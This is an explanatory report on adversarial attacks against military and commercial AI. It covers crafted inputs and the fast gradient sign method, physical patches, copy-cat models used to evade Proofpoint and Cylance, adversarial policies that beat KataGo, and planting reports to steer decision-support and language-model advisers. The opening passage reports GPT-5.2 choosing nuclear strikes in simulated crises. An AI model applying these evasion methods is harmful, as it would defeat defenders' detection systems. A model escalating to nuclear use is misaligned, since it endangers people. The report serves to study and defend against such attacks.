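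The forecasts failed badly when a deadline changed the opponent's behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but reached the level of nuclear use in every game with one. In one of these, after GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, Google's Gemini 3 Flash predicted an all-out conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into full nuclear war. Gemini had only its opponent's record to predict from. With a copy of GPT-5.2, it could have run the final turn in advance with the deadline included.

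## Crafted inputs against detection and recognition systems

A crafted input, such as Lohn's triceratops, is one that an adversary has designed to make a model err. Researchers call this an adversarial example.

### How a copy shows which changes matter

During training, a program calculates how fast the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly, and uses the results to adjust the weights. Someone who has the weights can keep them fixed and do the same calculation for the input, finding how fast the error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these rates for all the pixels is the gradient.

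Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the simplest way to use it in 2014, the fast gradient sign method. It makes a pixel slightly brighter if its slope is positive and slightly darker if its slope is negative:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original picture, *y* is its correct label, *L* is the model's error and ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of that error with respect to the picture. *ε* is the most that any pixel may change, so if *ε* is small, the altered picture will look the same to a person.

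Such small changes can work because a picture has so many pixels. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 brightness values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02, and adds the results. It gives a photograph of a truck a score of 1, which means a 73 per cent probability of "vehicle". The attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score. Each shift lowers it by only 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2, to −1, and the probability falls to 27 per cent. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02. A model can therefore work well despite dust and camera noise and still fail on a crafted input.

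In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so attackers often take many small steps and recalculate it after each one. An attacker with a copy of the model can do this quickly and privately. Without a copy, they might have to change one pixel, query the original, and repeat this 10,000 times to estimate a single gradient. Some search methods need fewer queries, and *ColorFD* (2026), a paper on attacking detectors for overhead imagery, mentions evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning. But the attacker still needs a way to query the original.

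### Why an input crafted on one model can fool another

An adversary without the weights can craft an input on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the original. In the simple classifier, suppose the substitute has the correct sign for 90 per cent of the weights. The attacker shifts 9,000 pixels the right way, lowering the original's score by 1.8, and 1,000 the wrong way, raising it by 0.2. The score falls from 1 to −0.6, and the classifier no longer labels the truck a "vehicle". With only 75 per cent of the signs correct, the score would fall to 0, on the boundary. The substitute can be wrong about many details as long as it gets most of the signs right, as models trained on similar pictures often do.

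Recent work reports that adversarial patches can transfer between quite different detectors. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), patterns designed on one detector also degraded others with a different architecture, though the attacks worked better on one set of images than on another. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patterns designed on two detectors at once had substantial effects on detectors not used in the design. Pedestrians and road traffic usually fill more of the picture than a truck filmed from above by a drone, so these results may not carry over to aerial surveillance.

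### What RAND's attackers gained from better information

If inputs crafted against one model also reliably fool another, an adversary may not need to steal anything. The RAND researchers Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested this in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 small images in ten categories such as cars, ships and dogs. It classified 73 per cent of unaltered images correctly. They then used the fast gradient sign method to attack it with 10,000 images from outside its training data, and varied what the attacker knew.

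| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, architecture and training data | 65 | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

An attacker without the weights had to train a substitute model. In the last row, the attacker also collected its own data and guessed the wrong architecture, yet the classifier's accuracy fell to 18 per cent. Random guessing among ten categories would score 10 per cent.

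These results weaken the case that theft is the main danger. An attacker with the stolen weights did only 10 points better than one with a home-made substitute, and only 2 points better than one with the architecture and training data. Even if an army kept its weights secret, an attacker could still make its classifier lose most of its accuracy.

However, a ten-point difference can matter more than it seems. By a rough calculation, the thief spoiled 65 of every 73 correct answers (89 per cent), and the attacker with the substitute spoiled 55 (75 per cent). If ten vehicles must all stay hidden and their chances are independent, the thief would succeed 31 per cent of the time and the other attacker 6 per cent.

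The experiment may also understate what a thief gains, partly because CIFAR-10 pictures are very alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their uninformed attacker may have done so well because its substitute model ended up very similar to the original. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to make them less similar, the classifier's accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 per cent. But blurring is a mild handicap compared with having no pictures from the defender's infrared camera.

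The thief also used a crude method, the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step. Someone with the weights could take hundreds and check the result after each. Any wrong answer counted as a success, but Lohn noted that forcing a specific wrong answer is harder without the right model.

The researchers counted every attempt, but a thief can first test each input on its exact copy, so the 11 per cent that fail would matter very little, at least where the input reaches the defender's model unchanged. An attacker with a substitute model doesn't know which quarter of its attempts will fail until it tries them on the original.

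Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon repeat the experiment on models it actually uses, and give priority to protecting weights and training data. (They also tested spare models and scrambled inputs as defences.)

### Patches on a Jeep

An attacker can fool a detection system with a patch, a printed or painted pattern placed on or near an object. This is more practical than altering every pixel in the camera's image, which requires breaking into the camera's network, and an intruder with that access could probably do more damage in other ways. The attacker uses a copy of the model to design a patch that still works after moderate changes in size, and limits it to colours that a printer can reproduce.

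The RAND team drove a Jeep around a high-desert site while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with and without patches. They used three detectors, each trained on a different set of aerial images, and gave the attacker complete knowledge of all three. Patches added to images digitally reduced detection to nearly zero.

The printed patches did much worse. From about 100 feet (30 metres) they confused the detectors, which in some frames identified the Jeep as two objects. Above that height they stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. If a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers 50 metres of ground from a height of 30 metres, a one-metre patch is about 38 pixels across. From 120 metres it is fewer than 10 pixels across, and most of the pattern's detail is lost.

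Zhang and colleagues conclude that patches would have to be at least as large as football fields to work at realistic surveillance distances, and so could protect only targets that rarely move. Their conclusion goes further than their test supports, because a distant surveillance aircraft would carry a longer lens, which shows both the vehicle and its patch in more detail. The number of pixels on the vehicle matters more than the distance. But the test does show that patches can be more fragile than the detectors they attack, since the detectors could still find the Jeep after the patches had stopped working.

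None of the detectors had a "Jeep" category, two had been trained on images of towns rather than deserts, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building. A detector trained on the target vehicle in similar terrain might be harder to fool.

### Newer physical tests

Patches have since worked from somewhat greater heights. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes tests with YOLOv3, a car detector whose weights the attacker knew. A printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres covered much of a car's roof. Cameras filmed the car from about 40 metres in a side street and about 60 metres above a car park.

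In the side street, the sheet reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its usual level. If the detector is normally 90 per cent confident and raises an alarm at 50 per cent, that is easily enough to hide the car. In the car park, the results ranged from 21 per cent in the shade to 75 per cent in one test in the sun, where the same car would still have raised an alarm. (Woo and Lee credit the physical results to an earlier publication, so the tests themselves may be older than 2026.)

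Long strips laid around the car worked better than the sheet on its roof in digital images, but worse in physical tests. An adversary with a perfect copy of the model could therefore have picked the wrong design if it had tested only on a computer.

Woo and Lee's digital tests also show how much an attacker can achieve without a copy of the model. They measured mean average precision, which scores how accurately a detector places and labels its boxes. It was 56 per cent for bare cars, 20 per cent with a random pattern on the roof, and 6 per cent with the crafted pattern. The random pattern was therefore enough to produce 36 points of the 50-point drop. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the crafted pattern, and their confidence measure supports this, since the crafted pattern reduced confidence by 73 per cent and the random one by 29 per cent. But a crew that only wants to stop the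 detector from finding its vehicle might get most of the benefit by covering it with a colourful tarpaulin.

Other tests agree with RAND's result. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that YOLOv3's confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.55 when researchers added patches digitally, but only to 0.88 when they printed the patches and placed them in the scene, a drop about a fifth as large. Results in this field depend heavily on the pattern, the detector and the light. Reported successes also call for caution, because Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original papers had shown hand-picked examples.

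### A glimpse every 3.3 seconds

RAND also argues that patches are a poor way to hide a moving vehicle. Even if a patch works in 99 per cent of video frames, the detector finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. Zhang and colleagues consider this enough for good software to track the vehicle.

According to a note to the calculation, it assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that a failure in one frame does not make a failure in the next more likely. On that assumption, the chance of staying undetected for a minute of video is 0.99 to the power of 1,800, or about one in 70 million. But consecutive frames show almost the same picture from the same angle, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next.

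Suppose instead that the view changes meaningfully only every 10 seconds, and that the patch still works 99 per cent of the time but either works or fails for the whole of each 10-second period. The detector then finds the vehicle about once every 17 minutes on average, and the vehicle has a 94 per cent chance of going undetected for a minute. The real figures probably lie between these extremes, and depend on how quickly the drone and the vehicle move relative to each other.

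An isolated detection is also less useful if the detector makes mistakes. If a model detects the real target in only 1 per cent of frames and draws a false box in another 1 per cent, false detections would be as common as real ones. Tracking software can separate them by looking for boxes that fit a plausible route, but this is harder when the boxes are seconds apart. RAND is right that long observation from changing angles favours the defender, but 3.3 seconds is too optimistic as a general estimate.

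### Radar reflectors and distorted speech

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from the echoes that a moving sensor receives, so it works at night and through foliage. Printed colours do not affect the picture, so an attacker has to change the echoes, for example with a corner reflector, a cheap metal object that returns a very strong echo and appears in the picture as a bright spot.

The RAND team tested this by computer simulation. They trained a detector on radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle, then added the echo of a one-foot reflector to the centre of each vehicle. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect. After they retrained the detector on pictures with reflectors, its precision recovered to 56 per cent.

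An adversary hardly needs a stolen model for this attack. When the researchers used the model to place three reflectors, the reflectors worked best close together near a single vehicle, which a soldier might well have guessed. The bright spots could also attract an analyst's attention. Comiter sees such weaknesses as inherent in the way models learn, not as fixable bugs. The retraining result is compatible with that view, because retraining removed one trick and left the attacker free to look for another. Retraining also helps only a defender who has noticed the trick.

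Simple methods worked well against speaker identification too. Zhang and colleagues used software that identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 per cent of the time. Imperceptible crafted noise reduced this to 70 per cent, ordinary static to 56 and a lower sampling rate to 32. However, they had crafted the noise to fool a speech-to-text model. The comparison therefore shows that crude distortion can beat noise crafted for a different task, but not that it would beat noise crafted on a stolen copy of the speaker-identification model.

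The crafted noise also stopped working when the researchers played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. They cite a later method, FAKEBOB, that needed only to query the target system and succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of over-the-air tests. However, laboratories usually run such tests in quiet rooms with the microphone next to the loudspeaker.

### Decoys may be a better use of a copy

RAND concluded that crafted inputs pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic work implies, but it studied only attempts to hide things. Its conclusion therefore doesn't cover decoys, which make a model detect something that isn't there. RAND left them out because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference.

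Decoys avoid several of the difficulties in the Jeep experiment. A decoy can stay in one place, so it can be large, and the adversary can choose its shape. It can also fail without much harm, whereas a camouflage pattern that failed half the time would be disastrous for a missile launcher's crew. Suppose analysts can check 200 boxes a day and the software normally draws 150. If the adversary sets out 450 decoys and only half of them work, the software draws 375 boxes. The analysts can then check only 53 per cent of them, and nearly half of the real targets go unchecked.

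Zhang and colleagues point out that the defender can retrain the model on decoys it has identified. An adversary with an up-to-date copy of the model could then test new decoys before deploying them. This is speculative, since it isn't based on any field experiment with crafted decoys, but it is at least as plausible a use of a stolen recognition model as designing a patch for a moving truck.

### Combining sensors

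A pattern that hides a truck from a camera usually does nothing to a radar or a radio receiver. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend sensor fusion, which combines detections from several kinds of sensor. Its value depends on the rule for combining them. In the following example, a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each find a real target 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of empty scenes. A crafted pattern cuts the camera's detection rate to 10 per cent.

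| Rule for an alarm | Finds target normally | Finds target when the camera is fooled | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| At least two of three sensors | 97.2% | 82.8% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three sensors | 99.9% | 99.1% | 14.3% |

Accepting an alarm from any sensor means the pattern hides almost no targets, but it also causes many more false alarms, which would make decoys more effective. Requiring two sensors to agree reduces the false alarms, but the pattern then hides about one target in six.

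The table is based on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. As a cautionary example, RAND cites a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser sensor, and two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

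Zhang and colleagues recommend that fusion software keep a running record of each object and match every new detection to it, even when the label changes. They base this on the accident, not on a military test of their own. The method would help against patches that work only from some angles, because the software would retain its record of the truck from the moments when it was visible. They also suggest running each camera image through models at several scales, since a patch designed for one size tends to fail at another. Both measures need computing power, and a cheap drone may carry only a camera and a small processor.

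### DARPA's attempt to test this in the field

In AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, Elie Alhajjar of the US Army Cyber Institute takes a more worried view than RAND. He argues that armies want to use AI mostly in territory the enemy controls or contests, where the enemy has the most influence over the surroundings and plenty of time to prepare attacks. This is a fair objection to experiments that a few researchers ran briefly in the desert, but it doesn't show that a determined enemy would succeed.

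DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme on the security of battlefield AI. The programme's page, *SABER*, states that nobody has demonstrated crafted-input attacks in operational settings and that the risks "remain largely unknown". *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (DARPA, 2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the inside of the model.

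SABER is a 24-month programme to build a "red team", a group that plays the enemy. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out two nine-month exercises. The red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle in one, and to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions in the other. The red team may combine physical tricks and crafted inputs with hacking and electronic warfare. The programme covers models for recognition and control, not language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

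The programme scores the red team on practicality as well as damage:

*R* = 1/(*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* is the time needed to prepare the attack and *C* is its cost, both on a common scale. The *θ*s are weights that add up to one. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed, *P* is 0.5. With a *T* of 0.4, a *C* of 0.3 and equal weights, *R* is 2.5. A patch the size of a football field might lower *P* but would raise *T* and *C*. DARPA wants *R* to rise by 20 per cent between the first and third experiments of each exercise.

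The teams that supply the vehicles and drones will give the red team access to them. The results should therefore show what a well-informed attacker can do, but will not by themselves show how much a stolen copy would help. Bastian, who manages the programme, also told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that research has focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data links and surroundings, which an enemy could also manipulate.

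No SABER results appear to be public yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests, so some of the work may continue into 2028.

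### Two cases from commercial security software

Physical conditions such as dust, distance and print quality help protect a vehicle detector from crafted inputs. They do not protect a model that reads files or messages, because an email, for example, arrives with exactly the words its sender chose. The clearest public case of someone copying a commercial product's model and using the copy to evade the original involved a model of this kind.

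Proofpoint's email filter put scores in the headers of the messages it processed. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, an attacker could collect these scores to build a "copy-cat" model and learn from it how to write emails that would score well. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* records that researchers at Silent Break Security did this and used what they learned to get malicious emails past the live system. Because the scores were in the headers, the researchers needed neither the model's weights nor an insider.

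In its defence, Proofpoint pointed out in *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that the copied engine detects spam and commonly works alongside another scoring service. As with combined sensors, a customer with both services may have been better protected than the copied engine alone would suggest.

The security company Intruder lists the flaw with a severity rating of 3.7 out of 10, or "low". The rating reflects a small loss of confidential information and no effect on the system's integrity or availability. It leaves out what an attacker can do afterwards with a copy of the model, so the leak of a model's scores looks minor. A military operator that ranks its flaws by such ratings could put this kind of leak near the bottom of the list.

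The other case involved Cylance, an antivirus product that used a model to decide whether programs were malicious. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber studied the product and found that it was too likely to rate files as safe if they resembled a particular video game. When they added harmless text from the game to malicious programs, the product classified many of them as safe, although they still worked. The researchers did not have to train a substitute model because the company had shipped the original to its customers, much as an army ships a model with every drone. The same text worked on many malicious programs, so the researchers did not need to craft a separate input for each one.

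## Steering decision-support systems into self-defeating choices

A decision-support system can harm its owner even when everything it reports is true. If an adversary moves bridging equipment up to a river, the sensors will detect it correctly, and the system may reasonably recommend sending the reserves there. If the adversary then crosses somewhere else, the recommendation will have helped the adversary by drawing the reserves away from the actual crossing.

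Armies have long used feints to lure away an enemy's reserves. An adversary with a copy of the defender's model can also test feints on it beforehand until it finds one that changes the recommendation.

### A feint tested in advance

Suppose a defender holds a river line with a northern and a southern sector, and keeps one brigade in reserve halfway between them. A model gives each sector a threat score and recommends sending the brigade to the one with the higher score. The model has learned from past exercises to add 8 points for each bridging unit near the river, 3 for each artillery battery that fires, and 1 for every ten trucks.

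The adversary plans to cross in the south. It needs two bridging units and 100 trucks there, which the model scores at 26 points if the southern guns don't fire before the attack. In the north it has 50 trucks and three batteries that fire every day, which score 14. The model would therefore send the brigade south, so the adversary uses its copy of the model to test some changes.

| What the adversary adds in the north | Northern score | Southern score | Brigade goes |
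|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 26 | South |
| 100 trucks | 24 | 26 | South |
| Two bridging units | 30 | 26 | North |
| Two bridging units, but the drones miss one | 22 | 26 | South |
| Three bridging units, but the drones miss one | 30 | 26 | North |

The adversary knows from its copy of the model that trucks would fail, two bridging units would work, and a third would protect the plan if one went undetected. Without the copy, it might have chosen trucks because they are easy to find and make an impressive column.

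On the day, three bridging units drive to the northern bank in full view. The model recommends sending the brigade north. The commander sees real bridging equipment in the drone video and agrees. When the brigade arrives after a five-hour drive, the southern guns open fire and the real crossing begins. The brigade now needs ten hours to reach the south, instead of five from its original position.

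The commander could limit the damage by sending only half the brigade, but that would also halve the help when a warning is genuine.

This case is easy to work out because the model has three weights and makes one decision. In a campaign, each of the adversary's moves affects what the model recommends next. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, too many to try one by one, so researchers have trained programs to search for the damaging ones.

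### Training an opponent against a fixed model

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. To make an adversarial policy, the attacker keeps the victim model fixed and has a second program play against it repeatedly. The attacker rewards the program whenever the victim loses, and training adjusts the program's weights so that it repeats the actions that led to the reward. The program only has to find situations that this victim handles badly, so it doesn't need to become good at the game in general.

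*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method using simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86 per cent. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the sight of it made the runner move poorly. The adversarial blocker had trained for less than 3 per cent as long as the runner.

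To test whether the adversarial blocker won just by getting in the way, the researchers hid its position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99 per cent of games, but its losses to the ordinary blocker rose from 47 to 78 per cent. The adversarial blocker had therefore been exploiting the same information that helped the runner against a normal opponent. A blocker that lay still or moved at random won less than 1 per cent of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win.

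The attackers could observe the runner's actions but not its weights, so an army with a stolen copy would have at least as much access. The army would also need to keep the copy fixed while training an attack against it, which is easy to do. Gleave and colleagues point out that operators of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so the fielded version may stay fixed too.

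### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so it had already trained against an opponent that was trying to win.

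The attackers could run any position through KataGo's network, but did not see its weights. Before each move, the attacking program looked ahead and used the network to predict KataGo's replies. This is the forecasting described earlier, except that the attacker also chooses which situations KataGo will face.

The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It worked only when KataGo did little or no searching ahead. The researchers blocked it with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new attacker against the repaired version. The new attacker exploited a more serious weakness by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed just one move before the capture.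 A commander who relied on a similar confidence figure would learn of the problem too late.

The attacking program won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting far stronger than any human player. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the attacking program lost to amateurs at ordinary Go.

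Training the program that beat the Go-playing system KataGo took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo itself, or 2,223 days on a single data-centre chip of the time. A hundred such chips would finish in just over three weeks, which a state could afford.

### What carries over to another program

Wang and colleagues also ran the attacker, unchanged, against two other superhuman programs, and it won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. An adversary that trained against the wrong model would therefore have lost nearly all of its advantage, which is good evidence that an accurate copy of the target matters for this kind of attack.

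People transferred the attack to other Go programs much more successfully than the attacking program did. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to build the trap without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero. Other players have since used the trap against ELF OpenGo and several other programs. The programs shared the same general weakness, but the exact moves needed to exploit it varied, and a person could adapt them during play.

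Replacing a stolen model with one from another supplier may therefore not protect a defence ministry. In the river example, an adversary's staff might learn from the copy that models trained on recent exercises overreact to bridging equipment. They could use that knowledge against the replacement without copying it, though they would no longer know whether two units or four were needed.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

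KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the ring trap was already under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. Wang's team then trained the attacker further against a repaired version, and the attacker won 47 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger repairs. Over nine rounds, they trained the defender against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the improved defender. They also attacked newer official versions of KataGo, which had been trained on more examples of the trap.

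| Defended program | New attacker's method | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official version, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Official version, May 2024 | Builds a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Long ring, found by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |

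The attacker in the last row used less than 5 per cent of the computing that went into training the defender. To a human player, the different rings look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training data but did not learn how to defend against rings in general.

The researchers also tested a different network architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, so they trained a strong program that used a vision transformer instead. The ring trap also worked against this program. The researchers suspect the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that plays only itself never faces an opponent who sets this trap. Wang's team suggests training against a varied population of opponents, which would need more computing.

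After the nine rounds of repairs, the defender beat all the earlier attackers when it had time to search, and making it lose at high search settings took more computing than before. An attack developed on last year's copy might therefore no longer work if the defender has discovered the same weakness and trained against it, but an adversary with a current copy could look for a new attack.

### Single false reports in CyberStrike

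*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists the environment and the model's observations as separate targets for an attacker. The Go attacker changed the environment by playing legal moves, just as the adversary did by driving real bridging units to the river. Other researchers have changed only what the model observes, which is closer to planting a false report.

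In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025) steered a model into self-defeating choices in CyberStrike, a game they built at the research organisation MITRE. The model commands four hackers trying to break into a target computer. Other computers protect the target, and at first the model doesn't know which computer protects which. If a hacker attacks a protected computer, the enemy strikes back and the hacker is out for the rest of the game. One of the four can eavesdrop to find out what is protected without taking that risk.

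The researchers trained several models, then changed one item in a model's picture of the network at one moment in a game. They calculated the change with the fast gradient sign method, which requires the model's weights. They then let the game finish without interfering again and compared the result with that of the same game without the false item.

For the model examined most closely, the most damaging item was whether computer 3 protected computer 2. A model that lacks this information may attack computer 2 too soon and lose a hacker. Eight of the ten most damaging items concerned protection between computers, which a human planner might have guessed.

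The best time for the false report would have been harder to guess. It helped the enemy most at the tenth or fifteenth step. In the first two steps it backfired on average, leaving the enemy with fewer computers than if it had done nothing. An adversary without a copy of the model might send its false report at the start, before the defender had learned much, and so improve the defender's play.

The team also tried attacks designed on one model against four others. Success depended more on the target model than on the model used to design the attack. This suggests that some models are fragile, and that an adversary might sometimes succeed using only a rough substitute for the target.

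CyberStrike is a long way from a fielded system. Its designers wrote the rules, so their simulation of it was perfect. They could change any input directly, whereas a real adversary would have to break into a data feed or deceive a sensor. The models also acted on their own decisions, with no officer to ask why a hacker was attacking an unexplored part of the network. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) describes a similar experiment, with much the same limits, in the strategy game StarCraft II, where altered inputs led a model commanding one side to choose worse actions and eventually lose.

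### Language models that read planted reports

An adversary can write text that becomes input to a language model used as an adviser. For example, the adversary can send a radio message that it expects the defender to intercept, or publish a statement that the defender's analysts will paste into a prompt.

The crisis simulations from Shrivastava's and Jensen's teams, described earlier, show that a model's advice can change with the wording of the prompt or the country it names. But neither team tested whether an enemy could push the advice in a chosen direction by planting reports, and a model that is sensitive to wording may still be hard to steer.

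An adversary with a copy of the model could search for wording that makes the advice it wants more likely. It might write 200 versions of a diplomatic statement, put each one into a likely prompt, run the copy 50 times per version, and keep the version that most often produces the advice to wait. But even if every version really led to that advice 30 per cent of the time, the highest-scoring of the 200 would reach nearly 50 per cent by chance. The adversary would therefore need to retest that version, and to do so in many different prompts, because the defender's staff write the rest of the prompt.

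Hidden commands, like those Chinese researchers put in pictures of tanks and warships, pose a different danger from false reports because they are meant to instruct the model rather than misinform it. A defender can filter out some commands before they reach the model, and an analyst who finds one knows that something is wrong. A false but plausible report contains nothing suspicious to filter, so the defender has to check it against other sources, as intelligence officers did long before language models.

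### How far the Go results apply to war

The attackers in Go had a perfect simulator because they knew all the rules, so a trap that worked in training would work in a real game against the same program. An army with a copy of a decision-support system knows how the system will respond to a situation, but it still has to simulate everything else, such as how fast the brigade drives and how long the southern defenders can hold out. A program trained in a poor simulation may learn to exploit errors that exist only there.

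These errors accumulate over a long plan. If the simulation correctly predicts each step 90 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, a one-step feint would go as planned 90 per cent of the time but a ten-step plan only 35 per cent. The ring trap develops over many moves, so its closest military equivalent would be among the least reliable. Short manipulations like the bridging units look much more practical, and an adversary could find them without training an adversarial policy.

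Go players also see the whole board, whereas in war the adversary doesn't know whether a drone noticed its bridging units or cloud hid them. This makes the defender's recommendation harder for the adversary to control. But the adversary can also hide its real preparations and display false ones, which no Go player can do, so hidden information doesn't clearly favour either side.

The Go attacker could play absurd moves because only the final result counted and KataGo never exploited them. A general who placed troops absurdly to provoke a particular recommendation would lose many of them if the defender's commander ignored the software and attacked. The adversary could penalise exposed troops in the training reward, but this would rule out some of the best traps.

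In other ways, Go was an unusually hard target. Wang's team chose KataGo because they expected it to be difficult to exploit. Tseng and colleagues note that an attacker in Go has only a limited set of legal moves, and that the program's average play is far better than any human's. A military model will probably have learned from much less experience and have to handle many more kinds of input. The Go experiments are therefore strong evidence that such models have exploitable weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that an enemy could find one in a simulation and then exploit it in battle.

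### Whether human approval would stop it

The Go attacker lost to amateurs, so even a mediocre human player could have won KataGo's games against it by taking over in time. Similarly, an officer who approves each recommendation might notice a trap that the software misses, but it is hard to know when to overrule software that is usually right.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than it deserves, in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. It found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are overconfident.

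In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

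In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public 9.0 per cent. These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they also count trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the rate was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

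Some of the public may have had good reason to switch. In practice trials, the public identified only 52 per cent of aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. The difference in switching between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy in these trials. They suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it, though the experiment can't prove that.

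The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would be a serious problem of the opposite kind. That figure is probably too high, because the 516 trials counted seem to include cadets whose first answer was already correct and who had no reason to switch. AI advice appeared in four of the nine conditions, so 236 cadets with five easy trials each should have seen it about 524 times in total, which is close to the paper's count.

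Telling officers to doubt their software more would be a poor defence against steering, because too much distrust can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues report that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

An adversary also benefits when users have come to trust the software. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that their adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. It is sensible to trust tested software more, but ordinary testing would not have revealed KataGo's weakness. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review that found people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

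### What the approving officer can see

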